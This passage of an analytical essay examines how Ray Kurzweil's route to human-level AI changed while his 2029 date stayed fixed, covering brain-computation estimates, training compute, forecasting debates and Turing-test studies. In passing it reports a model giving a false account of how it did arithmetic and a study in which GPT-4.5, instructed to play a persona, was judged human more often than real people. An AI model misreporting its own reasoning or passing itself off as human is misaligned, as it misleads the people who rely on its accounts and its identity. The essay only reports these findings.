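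His complaint about black boxes has held up best. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside one of the company's models. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model wrongly described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Researchers can now partly see inside the box, but their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It isn't clear that Kurzweil's modules would have been easier to understand. An engineer could check whether Smart Reply's subject-line network favoured a reply, but could not easily find out why, because that network was itself a small black box.

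### The 2024 account

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil presents the history of AI as a contest between two schools. The symbolic school wrote rules. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, combined hundreds of if-then rules to diagnose infections, and in one evaluation it did at least as well as the doctors. But rules interact. Ten rules can form 1,023 combinations, and a hundred can form more than a thousand billion billion billion. Even if very few combinations cause trouble, the system eventually reaches what Kurzweil calls the complexity ceiling, where fixing one mistake creates more than one new mistake.

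The connectionist school built networks of simple units that learn from data. In Kurzweil's view, one of their main advantages is that they let engineers solve problems "without understanding them". This is a large change from his 2012 plan to work out the brain's methods first. He also concedes that such networks tend to be black boxes, and doubts that efforts to make them transparent will keep up.

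Kurzweil blames the long delay mainly on hardware. In the 1960s Frank Rosenblatt showed him the Perceptron, a single-layer network that recognized printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt expected that more layers would solve this, but he died in 1971 without trying it. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved that a single layer cannot compute certain functions, such as "one or the other but not both", and funding dried up. A second layer is enough to compute this function, although Kurzweil writes that it takes a feedback step. One unit detects "either", another detects "both", and the output fires if the first is on and the second is off. Networks with many layers needed more computing power and data than anyone could afford until the mid-2010s. Between 1969 and 2016, the price-performance of computing rose by a factor of about 2.8 billion. Kurzweil compares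 connectionism with Leonardo da Vinci's flying machines, which had to wait for lighter and stronger materials.

The comparison is a good one, but besides the limits of hardware, researchers faced a mathematical obstacle that Kurzweil had mentioned in the MIT lecture, the vanishing gradient. The error signal that backpropagation sends back through the layers can shrink at each step. If it halves at each of 20 layers, only about a millionth of it is left, so the earliest layers hardly learn. Researchers had to find ways to prevent this before they could train networks of a hundred layers. Kurzweil called the solution fairly straightforward, but it took years to find, and faster chips alone would not have solved the problem.

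Kurzweil treats the 2017 transformer paper as another major breakthrough. *The human mind and AI are now closer than ever* (2024) quotes him as explaining that language models learn what words mean "from the contexts that words are actually used in". His main example is GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 with 175 billion adjustable connection strengths, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. Models of this size began to handle new tasks after a few examples, and later with none. Kurzweil reports that the philosopher Amanda Askell gave GPT-3 John Searle's Chinese room argument, which holds that a program could manipulate Chinese symbols without understanding them. The model responded with an analogy that appeared to be new, though a single good answer is weak evidence of understanding.

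More broadly, Kurzweil concludes that computation is the important ingredient. He recalls that Minsky still thought in the 1990s that the right algorithms could be enough. However, the transformer is itself an algorithm, and the breakthrough needed both the algorithm and the computation.

By 2024 Kurzweil had also stopped naming a brain-like hierarchy as the missing piece in AI. A review on JD Supra gives three of AI's shortcomings from the book: memory for long contexts, common sense and social interaction. The memory problem arises partly because transformers need more computing resources as texts get longer, an increase his own team had measured in 2018.

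### Has deep learning re-created the neocortex?

Kurzweil credits connectionism, but he also writes that deep learning is "re-creating the powers of the neocortex". The phrase could mean that engineers copied the neocortex, that it loosely inspired them, or that their systems can do similar things.

Deep learning did not copy the brain, and Kurzweil himself says that neural nets resemble mammalian brains only "roughly". *We Are the Borg*, in The American Scholar, quotes him going further and describing AI as using "arcane mathematical and statistical processes" very different from human thought. Neural networks in general can fairly be called loosely inspired by the brain, but that description fits the transformer's attention mechanism less well, because researchers first developed it to improve machine translation. Kurzweil's word "powers" most naturally suggests similar abilities, and on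 this reading he is largely right, at least about language.

Systems with similar abilities might also have come to work in similar ways without anyone planning it. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded brain activity from nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on their brains as they listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers fed the same words to language models and checked how well each layer's vectors predicted the brain activity at different moments around each word. In language areas such as Broca's area, deeper layers tended to match later activity, so the brain and the models seem to turn words into meanings in a similar order. This gives some support to Kurzweil's view that understanding language takes a series of increasingly abstract steps. But the model has dozens of separate layers, whereas the sequence in the brain unfolded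 over time within a single area, and a good statistical match does not show that the two perform the same computation.

The resemblance also seems to stop growing. *From Language to Cognition* (Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) compared models of eight sizes with the human language network at 34 points during training. The match improved mostly while the models were learning grammar. Later gains in world knowledge and reasoning improved it much less, and larger models were not reliably more brain-like. It appears that scaling can make a model more capable without making it much more like the language network. The models could still resemble other parts of the cortex, since people may do much of their reasoning outside that network.

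### Replacement, reinterpretation or continuity?

In engineering terms, Kurzweil mostly replaced his old route with a new one. The Markov models were gone by 2017, and the systems he now praises do not contain his hierarchy of modules.

Kurzweil's path can also be read as continuous. He was interested in neural networks before he went to college, and Henderson and colleagues based Smart Reply on his book. He also kept his theory of the brain. According to a Cato Institute review, the 2024 book still presents the neocortex as a hierarchy of modules and links connectionism to this structure. The reviewer wrongly places the neocortex inside the cerebellum, so the summary may not be reliable in detail. A passage in Goodreads' *The Singularity Is Nearer Quotes* shows that he still expects people to gain new kinds of thought by connecting to extra neocortex in the cloud. But continuity doesn't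 account for the 2018 lecture, in which he argued that deep learning lacked something essential that his hierarchy would provide, since language models then succeeded without that hierarchy.

The 2024 book is probably best described as a reinterpretation of Kurzweil's theory of the neocortex. In 2012 he presented the theory as a specification for engineers to follow, and by 2024 he was using it to explain why networks with many layers work so well. The theory is safer as an explanation, because nobody has to build anything from it, but it is also less useful. If any successful many-layered network counts as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, engineers can't use the theory to decide which network to build next.

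## Whether the 2029 date depended on the route

Kurzweil changed his account of how engineers would reach human-level AI but kept his date of 2029. That would be strange if he had derived the date from the original route.

### The premises behind 2029

Kurzweil's argument needs three premises. The first is that the human brain performs a certain number of calculations per second. The second is that the price-performance of computing improves regularly enough to predict the year in which that many calculations per second will become cheap. The third is that engineers will have the right software by about that time.

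Kurzweil held that human-level AI would need the right software as well as fast hardware. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he says that few people still doubted that computers would match the brain's capacity, but that some still doubted the software. His answer was a "grand project" to reverse-engineer the brain, which he compared with the Human Genome Project. The comparison makes brain research look more predictable than it was. Genome researchers could extrapolate from how many of about three billion letters they had read, but nobody can count how much is left to understand about how the brain works. Kurzweil partly conceded this when he added that scientists had most of the genome's raw data but still had to understand it.

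Kurzweil also relied on reverse-engineering the brain in his bet with Kapor. The rules allow any kind of computer, but according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he argued that he would win because this work would lead to programs that think like people.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil predicted that supercomputers would have enough power to emulate human intelligence by 2010 and personal computers by 2020. Effective software models would follow by the mid-2020s, and computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. As AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument, he expected the software because brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, databases of scans were growing about as fast, and researchers soon turned new data into working models. AI Impacts objects that he never measured software progress in years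 or compared it with hardware progress, so it is unclear why the software would be ready in time. This seems to me the weakest step in the argument, because yearly doublings can help predict when a scanner will resolve a single synapse but not when researchers will understand what the synapse does.

By 2024 learning from data had replaced brain reverse-engineering as the source of the software, but the change was less sudden than the books suggest. Kurzweil (2007), in *How Neuronanotechnology Will Lead to Melding of Mind and Machine*, expected general AI research and brain reverse-engineering to produce the Turing test result together. He also described a Google system that had worked out its own rules for translating between Arabic and English from translated texts, although nobody on the team spoke Arabic. He later claimed that connectionism had this advantage of solving problems people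 don't understand. He therefore had a second possible source of software long before he needed it, although he had no way to predict when that one would be ready either.

### How fast is a brain?

Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power has fallen over the years. In 1999 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he expected $1,000 to buy that much computation in about twenty years. A timeline in the German trade weekly Computerwoche, from an interview about his 2005 book, gives 2020 as the year $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

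| Year of estimate | Calculations per second | When cheap hardware would get there | Source for the hardware date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Around 2020 | Edge |
| 2005 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ | 2020, for the top of the range | Computerwoche |
| 2012 | 10¹⁴ | Well before 2020 | How to Create a Mind |
| 2024 | "About a trillion" (10¹²) | 2029 | Science Friday |

If the date came from N, changes in N should have moved it. Kurzweil reasoned this way in 2000, when a sceptic suggested that the brain might be far more intricate than he thought. He replied that an error of a factor of a thousand would delay the date by nine years, and a factor of a million by seventeen years. A lower N should likewise bring the date forward. The cut from 2 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁴ should have brought it forward by about ten years (7.6 doublings at 16 months each), and the further hundredfold cut to a trillion by about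 nine years (6.6 doublings), but the date did not move either time.

The trillion may be a slip. Kurzweil had just told Science Friday that a dollar bought 135 billion calculations per second, so a trillion would have cost about $7. If he meant a trillion per dollar, a $1,000 machine would perform 10¹⁵, in the middle of his 2005 range. His chart would reach that level in about 2027, close to 2029. But this reading doesn't fit his recollection that he got 2029 from the chart, because all his earlier estimates had the hardware arriving by about 2020, with the extra nine years or so allowed for the software.

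By Kurzweil's figures, the largest computers of 2012 were already fast enough to run a human-level mind. In the self-interview for How to Create a Mind, he put IBM's Sequoia supercomputer at about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which he estimated was equivalent to a hundred brains. A desktop computer reached only 10¹⁰, but personal computers could already hold the 20 billion bytes of memory he thought a mind required. The constraint was therefore software, yet in 2024 he said he had used the price-performance chart for most of his predictions.

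Cheap hardware has also arrived later than Kurzweil expected. In 2023, $1,000 bought about 1.35 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second. That is enough for a brain by his 2012 estimate, but at 16 months per doubling, $1,000 will not buy 10¹⁶ until about 2031, eleven years after the date in Computerwoche. In the 2007 talk, he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁹ in 2029, about 3,000 times the 3 × 10¹⁵ that the current trend implies. If the 2029 forecast can still hold despite an error that large, it does not depend closely on the price of hardware.

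### The cost of training

Kurzweil's best reply is that N measures the computing power needed to *run* a mind, and training one takes far more. If so, extra computing power would still be useful long after hardware had matched the brain, and 2012 would have been too early to train a mind, even for someone who knew how to build a transformer.

At 10¹⁴ calculations per second, a brain performs roughly 10²³ calculations by the age of thirty. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, or about three times the brain's total, and about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, or about 200 times. Its estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶, or about 5,000 times. Running at full efficiency at 10¹⁶ calculations per second, Sequoia would have needed about a year to train GPT-3 and more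 than sixty years to train GPT-4.

This explains well why human-level AI did not appear in 2012, but it is a weaker defence of how Kurzweil chose his date. He expected training to be fast, and pointed out that his old speech recognition systems had processed thousands of hours of recordings in an hour or two. The lifetime figure doesn't lead to 2029 either. In 2020, GPT-3 already had more than a thirty-year-old's worth of computation and was far from passing the bet's test. To get a date, Kurzweil would have had to know how many lifetimes of computation a machine needs, and nobody knew that in advance.

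### Yudkowsky and Cotra on brain estimates

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) against using estimates of the brain's computation to predict when AI will arrive. His main objection is that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The computation required also depends on the algorithm, and falls as researchers find better ones. Kurzweil's favourite example of software progress, the 43,000-fold gain in production planning, supports this. It equalled about twenty years of hardware improvement, with computation per dollar doubling every 16 months.

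Yudkowsky's targets included a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which is probably the most careful defence of such estimates. Without assuming that AI would copy the brain, Cotra used several biological comparisons to estimate the computation needed to train a transformative AI, meaning one with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The lowest estimate was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computation done by nervous systems during evolution, about 10⁴¹. She weighted these possibilities and allowed for better algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending. Her median date was around 2050, and she gave about an 8% chance that the necessary computation would be affordable by 2030.

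Yudkowsky seems right that this method can't produce a precise date. The gap between 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ is about 56 doublings, or 75 years on Kurzweil's trend, and in 2022 Cotra moved her own median earlier, to about 2040. But the comparison with a human lifetime has been more informative than he suggested. Models that hold fluent conversations on almost any subject took hundreds or thousands of times the computation of Kurzweil's thirty-year-old, which is a small error on a scale that runs to 10⁴¹. Brain estimates can roughly indicate when a shortage of computation will stop being a good reason to expect failure, but they could not have given Kurzweil a reason to choose 2029 over 2019 or 2045.

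Another problem with reading the date off a price-performance chart is that AI companies spent much more money. Training computation rose about 1,600-fold in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4. With price-performance doubling every 16 months, cheaper computing accounts for a factor of only about 13. The remaining factor of about 120 came mostly from buying more chips and running them longer.

Kurzweil could reply that his law covers this, since he wrote in 2005 that people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. He was right that spending would rise, but AI Impacts notes that when he calculated his 2045 date, he assumed the world's yearly spending on computation would grow only about tenfold by 2030. He did not foresee companies multiplying the budget for a single model a hundredfold in five years. Spending can't keep growing that fast for long, so a forecast that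 depends on it is less secure than one that depends on price-performance alone.

### The forecast in late 2026

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), the evaluation group METR reported that the length of tasks AI models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled human. The tasks mostly involve software, and the best model at the time could complete hour-long ones at about that success rate. Task lengths had doubled more than twice as fast as price-performance, so Kurzweil's chart would not have predicted the trend.

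Even if that pace never increased, models would reach tasks of roughly 250 hours, or about six working weeks, by the end of 2029. This projection makes Kurzweil's date look reasonable for software work, but task length doesn't measure whether a machine can pass for a person.

The best-known experiment on that question is *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego. They recruited 284 students and paid online participants. In each round, a judge spent five minutes messaging a human and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the human. When Jones and Bergen instructed GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real human. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, and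 ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

This was a fair test of whether a machine can fool ordinary people in a short chat. The bet is much harder, partly because its judges get two hours with each candidate, at least 24 times as long, and a contradiction or an implausible life story is more likely to emerge in that time. A committee also chooses the judges, and would presumably look for people who know how these systems fail. The test result also depended heavily on the acting instructions, without which GPT-4.5's rate fell to 36%. Companies generally train their models to be helpful assistants, not to pass for human, so Kurzweil may need somebody to build a system for the bet.

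Kurzweil has been strict about claims that a machine has passed the Turing test. In 2014 the organizers of a contest announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. Kurzweil found it lacking and published a transcript of his own conversation with it. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?*, he did not claim to have won the bet and expected a long period of dubious claims.

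Forecasters think he will probably win the bet. On the Metaculus question about it, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), 525 forecasters put the chance at 85% in late October 2025. A second question (Metaculus, 2022) asks when a machine will pass a long Turing test with well-informed judges who try to expose it. The central estimate that month was 10 May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. This forecast is noticeably less confident, since it leaves a substantial chance that no machine will pass before 2030. Both forecasts are over a year old, and the progress in 2026 would probably make them more favourable to Kurzweil.

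### Would a correct date vindicate either route?

If a computer passes the bet's test in 2028, Kurzweil will deserve a good deal of credit for a date that hardly anyone else accepted in 1999. But he will have reached a true conclusion from a false premise about the brain. The timeline in Computerwoche has computers simulating the entire human brain by 2025, and brain mapping has not come close to making that possible.

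A correct date would not vindicate deep learning either. Kurzweil gave deep learning the main credit only after it had begun to work, so he had not based the 2029 date on its success. The evidence for deep learning is what the systems can do, and it would be just as strong if the first machine passed the Turing test in 2035.

A correct date would give some support to a looser claim that Kurzweil has held throughout, that once computing is cheap enough, somebody will find the software to use it. This claim would explain why he felt no need to move the date when the route changed, but it does not imply 2029 in particular. By his own preferred estimate of 10¹⁴, the fastest supercomputer had matched the brain by 2005, and $1,000 bought as much computing by about 2022. "Soon after" the hardware could have meant 2015 or 2040. Kurzweil chose a year in between, apparently by judging how long the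 software would take, which his chart could not show.
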